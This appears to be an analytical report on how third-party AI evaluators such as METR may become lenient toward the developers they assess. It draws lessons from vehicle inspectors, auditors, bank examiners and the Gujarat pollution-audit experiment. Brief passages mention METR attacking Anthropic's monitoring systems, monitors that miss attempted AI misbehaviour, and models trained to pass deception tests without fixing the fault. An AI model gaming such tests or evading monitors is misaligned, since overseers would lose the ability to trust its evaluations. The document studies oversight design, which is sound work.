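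The cheating seems to be common. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

The 2008 study used more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004. Of the 14,766 inspectors, 1,104 had worked at more than one garage, and they did about 868,000 of the tests. Pierce and Snyder first estimated how readily each garage passed cars, using only tests by inspectors who worked nowhere else. They adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area and the month. They then checked whether the 1,104 inspectors' pass rates changed with the garage.

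When inspectors moved to a garage with a pass rate 10 percentage points higher, their own pass rates rose by about 1.9 points on average, or by 1.1 to 1.4 under a different statistical model. They therefore adopted between a tenth and a fifth of the difference between garages. Inspectors seem to have kept most of their own habits, although random error in the garages' estimated pass rates may have made the effect of moving look smaller than it was.

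The effect varied a lot among inspectors who held one job at a time:

| Group | Rise in an inspector's pass rate at a garage with a 10-point higher rate |
|---|---|
| All these inspectors | 2.0 points |
| At garages doing up to 1,000 tests in two years | 1.2 points |
| At larger garages | 4.0 points |
| Inspectors doing up to 1,000 tests in two years | 3.6 points |
| Busier inspectors | 1.0 point |

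Larger garages may have had more formal rules, or more colleagues who could see an inspector's work. The busiest inspectors were the hardest to influence. If AI reviewers are similar, an experienced reviewer will keep more of her own standard than a newcomer will, which is useful only if that standard is sound.

Inspectors also chose where to work. One who had already decided to become more lenient might have looked for a lenient garage, in which case the garage didn't cause the change. Pierce and Snyder say they can't rule this out or separate the influence of money, rules and colleagues. These garages had an average of 1.6 inspectors a day, so the influence of the workplace may often have been the influence of a single colleague.

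Clients also influence how lenient inspectors are. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that inspections were more lenient where garages faced more competition. Drivers there could presumably switch garages more easily, so the pressure came from clients and reached inspectors through their employers.

In AI evaluation, the garage corresponds to the evaluator and the driver to the developer, so an inspector who changes garages is most like a reviewer who leaves METR for Apollo. A reviewer whom METR moves from Anthropic to OpenAI keeps the same employer, so we might expect her standard to change even less. But an inspector may see a driver for only a few minutes, while an embedded reviewer spends months with a developer's staff, and the garage study can't show whether she would become attached to them.

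### Auditors with more than one bad audit

If one of an auditor's clients published false accounts, investors may wonder whether the auditor's other clients did too. Francis and Michas (2013), in *The contagion effect of low-quality audits*, studied this at the level of the audit office. They identified clients that had overstated their profits and later corrected them downward, then compared the same office's other clients with clients of offices that had no such corrections, using accounts from the year of the misreporting.

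Their measure was *abnormal accruals*, the part of a company's profit that has not yet appeared as cash and that its ordinary business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that an auditor let managers make the results look better than they were. Accounts audited by offices with a known failure had larger abnormal accruals, and the effect lasted for up to five years.

This seems to show that whole offices are lenient or careless, but a single bad auditor could produce the same pattern. Suppose an office has four partners with five clients each. Three partners let through false accounts at 5% of their clients, and the fourth at 20%. If one of the fourth partner's audits fails, the office's other 19 clients have an average risk of about 8%, compared with 5% in an office without such a partner. The whole office looks worse, even though 15 of those 19 clients have the usual 5% risk.

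*The Contagion Effect of Low-Quality Audits at the Level of Individual Auditors* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2017) could separate the two explanations because audit reports in China identify the individuals who did the work. Auditors who had performed a failed audit also did worse audits for other clients. This effect was weaker for women, for auditors with a master's degree and for those with more experience. There was little evidence that colleagues in the same office also did worse audits.

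The study suggests that many of the problems come from individual auditors. However, American offices may differ from Chinese ones, so it doesn't prove that a few bad partners explain Francis and Michas's results. An auditor's clients may also have something in common. If an auditor specialises in companies with messy accounts, several of her audits could go wrong even though she is as careful as her colleagues.

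Investors seem to blame the individual auditor as well. According to *Stock Price Contagion Effects of Low-Quality Audits at the Individual Audit Partner* (2019), when Chinese audit partners were linked to a fraud, share prices also fell at their other clients, which had not committed fraud. The falls were larger when the fraudulent company was larger and when the authorities punished the fraud sooner.

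An evaluator that names its reviewers moves some of the risk of exposure for leniency from itself to them. If the public blames the reviewer, the evaluator could dismiss her and keep most of its clients, but the discovery could count against her at another evaluator. This complicates the argument that having many clients keeps an evaluator honest because it could lose them all if exposed. Naming reviewers also lets outsiders check whether one person's reports are repeatedly too mild, although with so few developers this could take years.

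### Examiners who work inside a bank

A reviewer who works in a developer's offices effectively has two workplaces. Anthropic compares the six METR employees in its offices to bank examiners. According to the French technology site Clubic, the argument is that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous risks in time. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

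The best-known criticism of resident examiners comes from a report that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned on itself. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, told the Senate that the bank's president, William Dudley, called him in late spring 2009 and asked him to carry out a project on systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system (Beim, 2014). Beim had already advised the bank on how it examined banks.

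A 27-page report found that bank supervisors had been too deferential. According to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs and often thought avoiding confrontation would help. They were reluctant to press banks to change. One supervisor described his own experience as "regulatory capture".

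But much of the problem was inside the Federal Reserve Bank itself. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) relays the report's findings that managers wanted consensus and layers of vetting weakened examiners' conclusions. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their superiors. Gatekeepers used the power that secrecy gave them to protect the banks.

Even if an examiner had resisted every pressure from the bankers, her own managers could therefore still have softened her findings. Like the garage study, this suggests that an examiner's employer can make her more lenient, whatever she thinks of the client.

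The report relied partly on the opinions of insiders, who can't tell us how many problems a less deferential examiner would have found. Deferential examiners may also be much better than none, since the banks that got more of the Federal Reserve's attention had safer loans. But the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570* records that former employees later made further troubling claims about the teams examining JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, including that the New York Fed did not value expertise.

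METR's staff have more reason than bank examiners to be deferential, because Anthropic can end the arrangement. Even the examiners, who had legal power, thought they needed the bankers' goodwill. But METR can publish its findings, and managers can't soften public findings unnoticed as easily as confidential ones.

Clubic reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others doubt METR's independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the AI safety movement. These ties don't show that METR is lenient, but people who share a background may share assumptions and so overlook the same things.

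### Moving reviewers around

Regularly rotating embedded reviewers can keep them from becoming too close to the people they assess, and a new reviewer may notice what the previous one missed. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff. He thinks METR's six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the material.

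The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) describes a similar problem when the New York bank expanded its supervision staff by 18%. Many of the new staff had valuable industry experience but could need time to learn to think like supervisors. According to the memorandum, absorbing so many at once significantly increased the risk of operational problems.

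Suppose a reviewer needs three months to learn how a developer works. She spends a quarter of her time learning if she stays for a year, and an eighth if she stays for two. An evaluator with six embedded reviewers who each stay for a year could replace one every two months, so that only one or two are learning at any time. If it replaced all six at once, nobody on the team would know the developer well at first.

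Rotation works best if reviewers become lenient gradually. But Pierce and Snyder found that inspectors adjusted to a new garage almost immediately, with no sign of a stronger effect after the first month. They were cautious about this result because their data didn't show when inspectors had started their first recorded jobs. The electricity commissioners Leaver studied were, if anything, tougher when they had longer terms. So rotation could prevent friendships that develop slowly, but it won't do much about pressure that a reviewer feels from her first day.

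### METR's separate team

METR keeps its embedded team's work separate from its other work. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing.

This separation reduces the risk that Anthropic's secrets will leak through METR, for instance to another developer. It may also protect the team from pressure from colleagues. A METR researcher who needs Anthropic's help with another project might urge the team to soften a harsh finding if she could read a draft. However, the embedded reviewers still work for METR and know that it wants to keep its access, which puts pressure on them that the separation can't remove.

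METR gives up a second opinion from some of the people who know Anthropic best. Suppose the embedded team overlooks 20% of serious problems, and a colleague would catch half of those if she read the same evidence. Her review would cut the share missed to 10%. Separate teams may also come to apply different standards without noticing, since neither can check how the other judges similar evidence.

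Even with this separation, Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture from the embedded team. According to Clubic, this is because the evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak the details. Anthropic says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes are high enough.

A reviewer who worked only with Anthropic might be able to see more, but she would have no other developer to compare it with. Moving her to OpenAI after a year would give her that comparison, but she would bring what she knew about Anthropic to a competitor.

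## What changes when findings about one developer inform the assessment of another?

An evaluator that compares developers can recognise weak safety work that it might otherwise have to excuse. But developers that fear leaks may show the evaluator less, and finding a fault at one developer may reveal that the evaluator missed the same fault at another.

### Comparing one firm with the others

A firm usually knows better than its overseer what it could have achieved. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed solving this by paying each firm according to the costs of similar firms. Suppose a regulator pays several identical local monopolies, which each have costs of 10 per unit and could cut them to 6 by spending another 2 per unit. If the regulator pays each firm its own costs, no firm gains by making the cut. If it pays each firm the average of what the others spend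 in total, a firm that makes the cut before the others receives 10, spends 8 and keeps 2. Once the others have made the cut, they spend 8 each, so a firm that still spends 10 loses 2. Every firm therefore makes the cut. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, uses a similar method, paying hospitals a set amount for each type of diagnosis.

An evaluator can use the same comparison to interpret its tests, though it doesn't set developers' incomes. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards block 90% of an easy set of attacks and 60% of a hard set, while a careless developer's block 60% and 30% respectively. The evaluator thinks its set is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that any developer has an 80% chance of being careful.

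In a hypothetical audit, an evaluator starts out 80% confident that developer A was careful. A's safeguards then block 60% of the attacks in a test. Either A was careful and the attacks were hard, or A was careless and the attacks were easy, and the evaluator's confidence stays at 80%. Developer B's safeguards then block 90% of the same attacks. This is possible only if the attacks were easy, so A must have been careless. Without B's result, A could have attributed its score to the difficulty of the test.

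Comparing developers can also mislead the evaluator if their choices were not independent. Suppose the safeguards of four developers all block 60%. If each developer decided independently how careful to be, it is very unlikely that all four were careless, so the evaluator should be 99.6% confident that they were careful. But if they copied the same method from each other, or all took the same shortcut, four results provide no more evidence than one, and the evaluator should still be only 80% confident.

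As with rankings, the comparison fails if all the developers cut their safety work together. They can do this without an agreement, because each can see what the others publish and release.

Shleifer's scheme also works for firms that differ, as long as the regulator can observe the differences and adjust for them. Some differences between AI developers are easy to see. For example, a developer that lets anyone download its models can't monitor their use as closely as one that runs them on its own servers. But with only four or five developers to compare, an evaluator can't estimate very precisely how much to adjust for such differences.

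Some evidence from accounting suggests that sharing knowledge between assessments helps. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices* finds that clients corrected their accounts less often where partners in the same office had more opportunity to share industry knowledge. A finding about one client can also bear directly on another's accounts. The audit firm Grant Thornton once questioned whether a client would ever collect money from a customer, because the firm had learned that the customer, also its client, would be unable to pay.

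### When rivals fear leaks

When the audit firms Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young merged in 1989, the new firm had both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo as clients. It gave up PepsiCo, apparently at Coca-Cola's request. In his dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, Daniel Aobdia tested whether rivals generally avoid sharing an auditor. He published a version of this work in 2015.

Rivals may also have good reasons to share an auditor, such as its knowledge of their industry. Aobdia therefore looked for events that changed how much a leak would harm a company without changing these benefits. Large tariff cuts, for example, exposed American industries to more competition and so made secrets more valuable. After such cuts, the chance that two companies in the same industry shared an auditor fell by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 19%. In Texas, it became easier for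 employees to move to a competitor, so secrets could leak through them instead of through an auditor. Rivals there became about 1 point more likely to share an auditor, compared with an average of 22%.

These effects are modest, and some rivals may have worried about appearing to collude. But Aobdia also found evidence that information passes between clients. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, companies that had shared it as their auditor made less similar investment decisions. Leaks are hard to observe. A company called Consolidata sued Grant Thornton over one and won, which gave every auditor a reason to conceal any later leak.

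Rival companies may mind sharing an individual auditor more than sharing an audit firm. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2020) found that rivals were less likely to share an audit partner when leaks would be more harmful, but that they still shared an audit office. When companies weren't concerned about leaks, sharing a partner seemed to lower their fees and reduce errors in their accounts. If AI developers think similarly, they may accept a shared evaluator as long as it assigns different reviewers to each developer.

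Zhao (2021) studied the effects of American states adopting a legal doctrine that limits employees' moves between rivals. On average, rivals became no less likely to share an audit office. Companies with trade secrets did avoid a rival's audit office, but less so if it belonged to a large, reputable auditor. A good record of confidentiality might similarly reassure an AI developer.

Companies also seem to worry less about sharing an auditor when they have the same owners. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) describes a study of nearly five million yearly pairings of companies in the same industry. Pairs with a common investor were 4.2% more likely to share an auditor. When BlackRock bought Barclays Global Investors in 2009, companies that gained a common owner became 7.9% more likely to share one. This is plausibly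 because an investor that owns both companies loses less if one learns from the other.

Some of the information that passes between clients is public. Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) found in *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?* that companies with the same audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs. Among companies that began sharing an office because Andersen's collapse forced them to change auditors, citations rose by 6.0%. Patents are public, so the auditors may simply have helped clients recognise which inventions were worth building on. An evaluator could similarly help developers by pointing them to published safety methods that worked elsewhere.

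The reluctance Aobdia found was stronger in industries with few competitors and among secretive manufacturers. Frontier AI developers also have few competitors and keep many secrets. But a developer that distrusts a shared evaluator has few others to choose from, so it may keep the evaluator and disclose less to it.

This loss of candour can outweigh the gain from comparison. Suppose an evaluator finds half of the faults in the records it sees, and comparing developers raises this to 65%. If developers would have shown it 100 faulty records but now show it only 70, it finds 45 or 46 faults instead of 50. At these rates, the evaluator finds more faults by comparing developers only if they still show it at least 77% of the faulty records they would otherwise have shown.

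### A fault that the evaluator missed before

Suppose an evaluator gives developer A's model a clean report and later finds a serious fault in developer B's model. Both developers trained their models in the same way, so A's model has the fault too. If the evaluator reports the fault, people will check A's model and learn that the evaluator missed it.

Suppose a competent evaluator catches this fault 80% of the time and a weak one catches it 40% of the time. The public initially thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be either, and believes a clean report until someone finds the fault.

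| What the public learns | Confidence that the evaluator is competent |
|---|---|
| The evaluator found the fault at B and had never assessed A | 67% |
| Nothing, because the evaluator stayed silent | 50% |
| The evaluator missed the fault at A and found it at B | 40% |
| Somebody else found the fault at both after two clean reports | 10% |

Reporting the fault would improve the reputation of an evaluator that had worked only with B, but it hurts the reputation of one that had also cleared A, even though doing so is useful. In this example, the second evaluator is better off disclosing only if there is at least a 25% chance that somebody else will find the fault.

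Having more clients can make this worse. If the evaluator had missed the fault at three developers before finding it at the fourth, disclosing it would lower the public's confidence to 7%. Disclosure would then be in the evaluator's interest only if somebody else was at least 88% likely to discover the fault. Somebody else probably is more likely to discover it when four models have it, but perhaps not that much more likely. In the earlier examples, serving more developers protected an evaluator's honesty because the evaluator had more to lose from exposure, but here it also means there are more past reports that an honest finding could discredit.

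Corona and Randhawa analysed a similar trap in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* (2010). In their model, an auditor with one client over time may discover a misstatement that it should have caught the year before. Reporting it would reveal the auditor's own failure, but staying silent would leave even more to explain the next year. An evaluator of several AI developers can fall into this trap even at a developer it has never assessed before, because reporting a problem there may reveal that it missed the same problem at another developer.

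An individual reviewer who discovers that a colleague missed something at another developer may also want to keep quiet, to protect both the colleague and herself. *The contagion reputational effects of failed individual audit partners* (2023) finds that when one audit partner fails, colleagues can also lose market share if they have worked in a team with that partner or lack a track record of their own.

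Núñez (2007), in *Can self regulation work?*, studies this problem for self-regulatory organisations, such as professional bodies that police their own members. In the version without bribes, he finds that such an organisation is effective against fraud only if exposing a member improves the organisation's reputation. That depends on whether consumers see an exposed fraud as a sign that the organisation is vigilant or that it has been letting fraud through.

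Even if exposing a member would help the organisation, the member has a reason to pay for its silence. If exposure is worth 17 to the organisation's reputation and the member would lose 30 through outside punishment, any bribe between 17 and 30 leaves both the organisation and the member better off. A developer could offer an evaluator access instead of money.

Disclosing a fault can do less damage to an evaluator's reputation if the evaluator found it with a new test. If nobody could have found the fault in March, the clean report on A isn't evidence of incompetence, and reporting the fault at B raises the public's confidence to 67% again. But the public has to know what the evaluator tested in March, so a report that lists its tests is easier to correct later than one that only calls a model safe.

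Outside checks also help. Núñez (2016) analyses repeated dealings between a self-regulatory organisation and consumers who can't see how vigilant it is. He identifies five obstacles to vigilance, but finds that a public regulator alongside the organisation can give it a stronger reason to look for fraud. In the example with A and B, disclosure would be worthwhile if a regulator had a 30% chance of finding the fault independently.

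### How American nuclear plants share lessons

The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams to inspect its members' plants, and some of the reviewers work at other plants. These reviewers can compare what they see with their own plant and use good ideas there. INPO also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses to all its members.

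The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't publish the grades it gives to plants. But Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the heads of the power companies learned each other's grades at private meetings, where a bad grade was embarrassing. INPO thus used a kind of yardstick comparison in private. Staff at a plant could speak more freely because their admissions would not appear in a newspaper, but outsiders couldn't check whether INPO's grades were too generous.

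The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of private pressure. INPO had criticised its management for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then severely criticised the company to its directors, and its top executives left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the regulator behind it, which fits Núñez's conclusion about combining self-regulation with public regulation.

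Power companies had two reasons to be candid, which AI developers mostly lack. Many of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by helping each other. They also expected an accident at any plant to damage the whole industry, as Rees's title suggests. A serious AI incident could likewise lead to new rules for every developer, but a developer that helps a rival fix its models may lose customers to that rival.

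### METR's joint report on four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, combined evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also shared non-public information on what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

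METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could remove details or have METR present them anonymously. METR then wrote the public report, which is more than 300 pages long according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

The public report names the four participants, but its overall assessment is about AI agents inside such companies generally. Some evidence is linked to a named company, such as METR's findings from attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, which it included with the other information from Anthropic. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. It could make these comparisons itself, but readers would find them harder to make.

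The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. However, the companies had already controlled which of their secrets went into the draft. METR noted a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

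A company could also leave the project without METR telling anyone, provided it hadn't yet approved the use of its information. This probably made companies more willing to join, but it could bias the results. Suppose the monitoring systems of four companies miss 5%, 10%, 15% and 50% of attempted misbehaviour, an average of 20%. If the company with the worst system leaves, the average falls to 10%, and the industry looks twice as safe. All four named companies stayed to the end, but readers couldn't know if a fifth had left.

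METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these compromises, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

### Names, pools and methods

An evaluator can use what it has learned at one developer to help others without publishing everything. It can publish *named findings*, which it attributes to a specific developer, or *pooled findings*, which combine results from several developers. Or it can share its *methods*, such as a new test, without the results.

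| What the evaluator shares | Developers' candour | Chance that leniency comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Named findings | Lowest | Highest |
| Pooled findings | Higher, if nobody can work out who did what | Lowest |
| Methods only | Usually highest | High if outsiders can run the tests, low otherwise |

Named findings put the most pressure on a weak developer, because customers can compare it with its rivals. They also make an evaluator's claims easier to check, since a former employee or a second evaluator knows which company each claim is about. For example, METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and an updated one, with an appendix that explains the differences. Readers can see how METR's judgment changed, which would be much harder if the review had covered four unnamed companies. The drawback is that a developer will admit less if it expects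 to be named beside every admission.

Pooling findings protects developers only if there are enough of them. If an evaluator reports that the monitoring systems of two developers, A and B, miss 15% of attempts on average, and A knows that its own misses 10%, A can work out that B's misses 20%. With four developers, A can calculate only the average of the other three.

A pooled finding can also stop protecting a developer's anonymity after publication. Suppose the evaluator reports that one of four developers lost control of an AI agent, without naming it. The other three come under suspicion, so each has a reason to announce that it wasn't the one. Once all three have done so, everyone knows it was the fourth. The three may still keep quiet, since each could need the same anonymity in the future.

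If they keep quiet, a lenient evaluator is hard to catch. When developer A's model later turns out to be dangerous, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator missed the problem or found it and mentioned it only in a vague sentence about "some developers".

Sharing only methods reveals the fewest secrets. Financial auditors already do something like this, because their profession doesn't treat general knowledge gained from working with a client as confidential. An evaluator that finds a new kind of deception at B can build a test for it and run it at A without telling A where the idea came from. The evaluator should probably wait a while after visiting B, since A may otherwise guess the source.

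If the evaluator publishes the test, independent researchers can run it on released models and might find faults in models the evaluator had cleared. An evaluator with past mistakes to hide therefore has a reason to keep a good test private. Publishing a test also lets developers train their models to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

Whether the evaluator should share a test for a fault or name the developer that has it depends partly on how common the fault is. If most developers probably have it, a shared test lets each of them find and fix it without anyone having to admit to it first. But a test puts little pressure on a developer that finds the fault and releases the model anyway, so the evaluator has to name that developer to put more pressure on it.

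## Which rules reduce leniency, and what do they cost?

The best-supported remedy is to stop firms from choosing and paying their own auditors, and to repeat a random sample of the auditors' work. When researchers tried this in India, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Weaker rules, such as a limit on how long an auditor could serve the same client, had already failed there. Adding more evaluators can make leniency worse if developers choose among them.

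### An experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its water and air pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator.

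Strict rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and they let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

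The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 plants in two regions that appeared to need an audit. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

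Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took readings at some plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles show what the auditors had been doing:

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Engineering colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particles, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced that share by 23 percentage points.

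Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, although the plants under the new rules were, if anything, cleaner. These auditors were stricter or milder depending on who had hired them, unlike vehicle inspectors, who kept most of their habits when they changed garages. So better terms from Anthropic wouldn't necessarily make an evaluator more honest about OpenAI.

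About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because they put less pollution into the water. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over. The average reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, so a few extreme readings account for part of it.

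Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began receiving pay for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat visits. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors.

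### What AI evaluation could copy

An independent body could assign evaluators to AI developers at random. Few evaluators are qualified to study any one risk, but even a lottery among three would help, because a developer that would have chosen the most lenient one would get it only a third of the time. If the developer could veto one of the three, it could veto the strictest and raise its chance of getting the most lenient to a half.

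The main drawback is that a new evaluator has to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning is expensive.

In one way, an AI assessment is easier to repeat than a pollution assessment. A plant's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can save the exact version of a model that the first evaluator tested. A second evaluator can then run the same tasks and compare success rates. Judgments such as METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research are harder to check, because two careful teams could honestly disagree.

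Paying for accuracy is riskier to copy. In Gujarat, accuracy was judged against the colleges' readings. If an AI evaluator earned more by agreeing with a second team, it would have a reason to report what most teams would find. It would probably lose money by reporting a deception that only one team in ten would notice. It would be safer to reward agreement on simple measurements and leave discoveries out of the pay formula.

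The experiment also suggests that such rules would make reports more honest, but it is weaker evidence that they would make AI models safer. Plants reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and no regulator with similar power backs AI evaluators.

### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a version of Gujarat's central pool. AI companies would pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, or between $10 million and $50 million for a top company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The fund would also need a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

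A fund that paid for evaluations would help an evaluator such as Apollo Research, which charges fees, more than METR, which doesn't. A developer could still limit either one's access, so the fund would also need the power to require access.

A fund also makes evaluators depend on all the developers rather than on one. No developer could punish a harsh report by withholding its fee, so evaluators would have less reason to favour their best client. But all the developers would benefit from easier tests, and could jointly press the fund for them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, should provide the initial money. Fixing contributions by a formula would make joint pressure harder, provided that companies couldn't stop paying.

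When developers pay evaluators directly, a cheaper reform is to require payment upfront. In 2008 an agreement between New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and credit rating agencies required issuers to pay for ratings this way. This stops a client from withholding the fee after a bad result, but the client can still go elsewhere next time.

### Guaranteed access and a second opinion

In the simple repeated game described earlier, leniency pays if *c* ≤ δ*v*, where *v* is the value of one round of access and *c* is the expected damage from exposure. A contract can weaken the developer's threat by guaranteeing access for several rounds, whatever the evaluator reports. If the contract lasts *T* rounds and the developer renews it only after mild reports, leniency pays only if

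*c* ≤ δ^*T* × *v*

With *v* = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit on *c* is 9 for one round, 7.3 for three and 5.3 for six. The evaluator in the earlier example, where *c* = 8, becomes honest if the contract guarantees at least three rounds.

Such a guarantee may leave a developer stuck with a careless evaluator. The contract could let the developer end the engagement for leaks or serious misconduct, but someone other than the developer should decide whether these have occurred, because the developer could call a harsh report misconduct. The contract would also have to define access in detail. Otherwise the developer could keep the evaluator but give it fewer interviews and older records.

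Repeat assessments raise *c* instead. Suppose exposure would cost the evaluator 40 and has a 5% chance of happening without checks, so *c* is 2. If a second evaluator repeats a random fifth of all assessments and always recognises leniency, the chance of exposure rises to 24% and *c* to 9.6, which is just enough to make honesty more profitable under a one-round contract. If the second evaluator recognises leniency only half the time, *c* is 5.8, which is enough only if the contract also guarantees about six rounds.

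Repeating a fifth of assessments takes about a fifth more work from people who are already scarce, and it shows a developer's secrets to another team. It also matters who does the checking. The engineering colleges that did it in Gujarat could never compete for the plants as clients. If METR and Apollo checked each other's reports in alternate years, each would have a reason to go easy on the other, which would be checking its reports the next year. A government institute might be a better choice, but the UK's institute also helps to fund METR.

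An evaluator could instead form a second team that has no contact with the developer. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one credit rating agency, where a more business-oriented team issued ratings and another team monitored them afterward. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. An internal team is cheaper and requires sharing fewer secrets, but it works for the same managers, who may not want to publish a disagreement.

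### Caps, shareholdings, cooling-off periods and rotation

Some rules let the developer choose its evaluator but try to limit how much the evaluator depends on it. The most direct is a cap on income from one client. Gujarat's rules didn't cap income, but a team auditing its full 15 plants would have got only about 7% of its work from each on average, and auditors still filed false reports. There are too few AI developers for an evaluator to get its share from each that low. A cap on fees also wouldn't limit the access and free tokens that METR receives.

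Shareholdings are easier to regulate. An evaluator can keep anyone who owns part of a developer off that developer's assessment, as Apollo does. But if the evaluator serves several rivals, this may not be enough. A reviewer with OpenAI shares has a reason to be mild about OpenAI and harsh about Anthropic, so the rule should also keep shareholders off assessments of the developer's competitors. This would exclude some of the best candidates, because people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares.

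Cooling-off periods make a reviewer wait before taking a job at a developer she has assessed. They reduce the value of a job offer as a reward for leniency, but perhaps not by much. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a job that would be worth 100 to a reviewer if she started now is still worth 81 if she has to wait two years. The wait also delays the reward for reviewers whom developers want to hire for their skill. In a small labour market, it may deter some people from becoming reviewers.

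Rotation forces an evaluator to leave after a fixed period. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation for auditors, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act did not include it. Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate evaluators that work with a single AI company, much as British listed companies must change their auditors.

However, rotation means an evaluator regularly needs new clients. If developers choose their next evaluator and know which ones are lenient, an evaluator that has to leave Anthropic in three years may want OpenAI to see it as lenient. This could be why Gujarat's three-year limit did so little, since auditors there could build a reputation for leniency among plants in general. Rotation should work better if someone other than the developer chooses the next evaluator.

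### What the public gets to read

A right to publish makes leniency riskier by giving outsiders more to check. The drawback is that reports may reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model, which is why current contracts allow redactions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in which outsiders could read a summary or a redacted report, while the developer's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator would receive the full version. A regulator with the full version could notice if the public one was too mild. The developer's board would be a weaker check because it may also prefer the milder version.

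Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state which of four levels of assurance it provides. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. These labels would make it harder to present a shallow audit as a thorough one.

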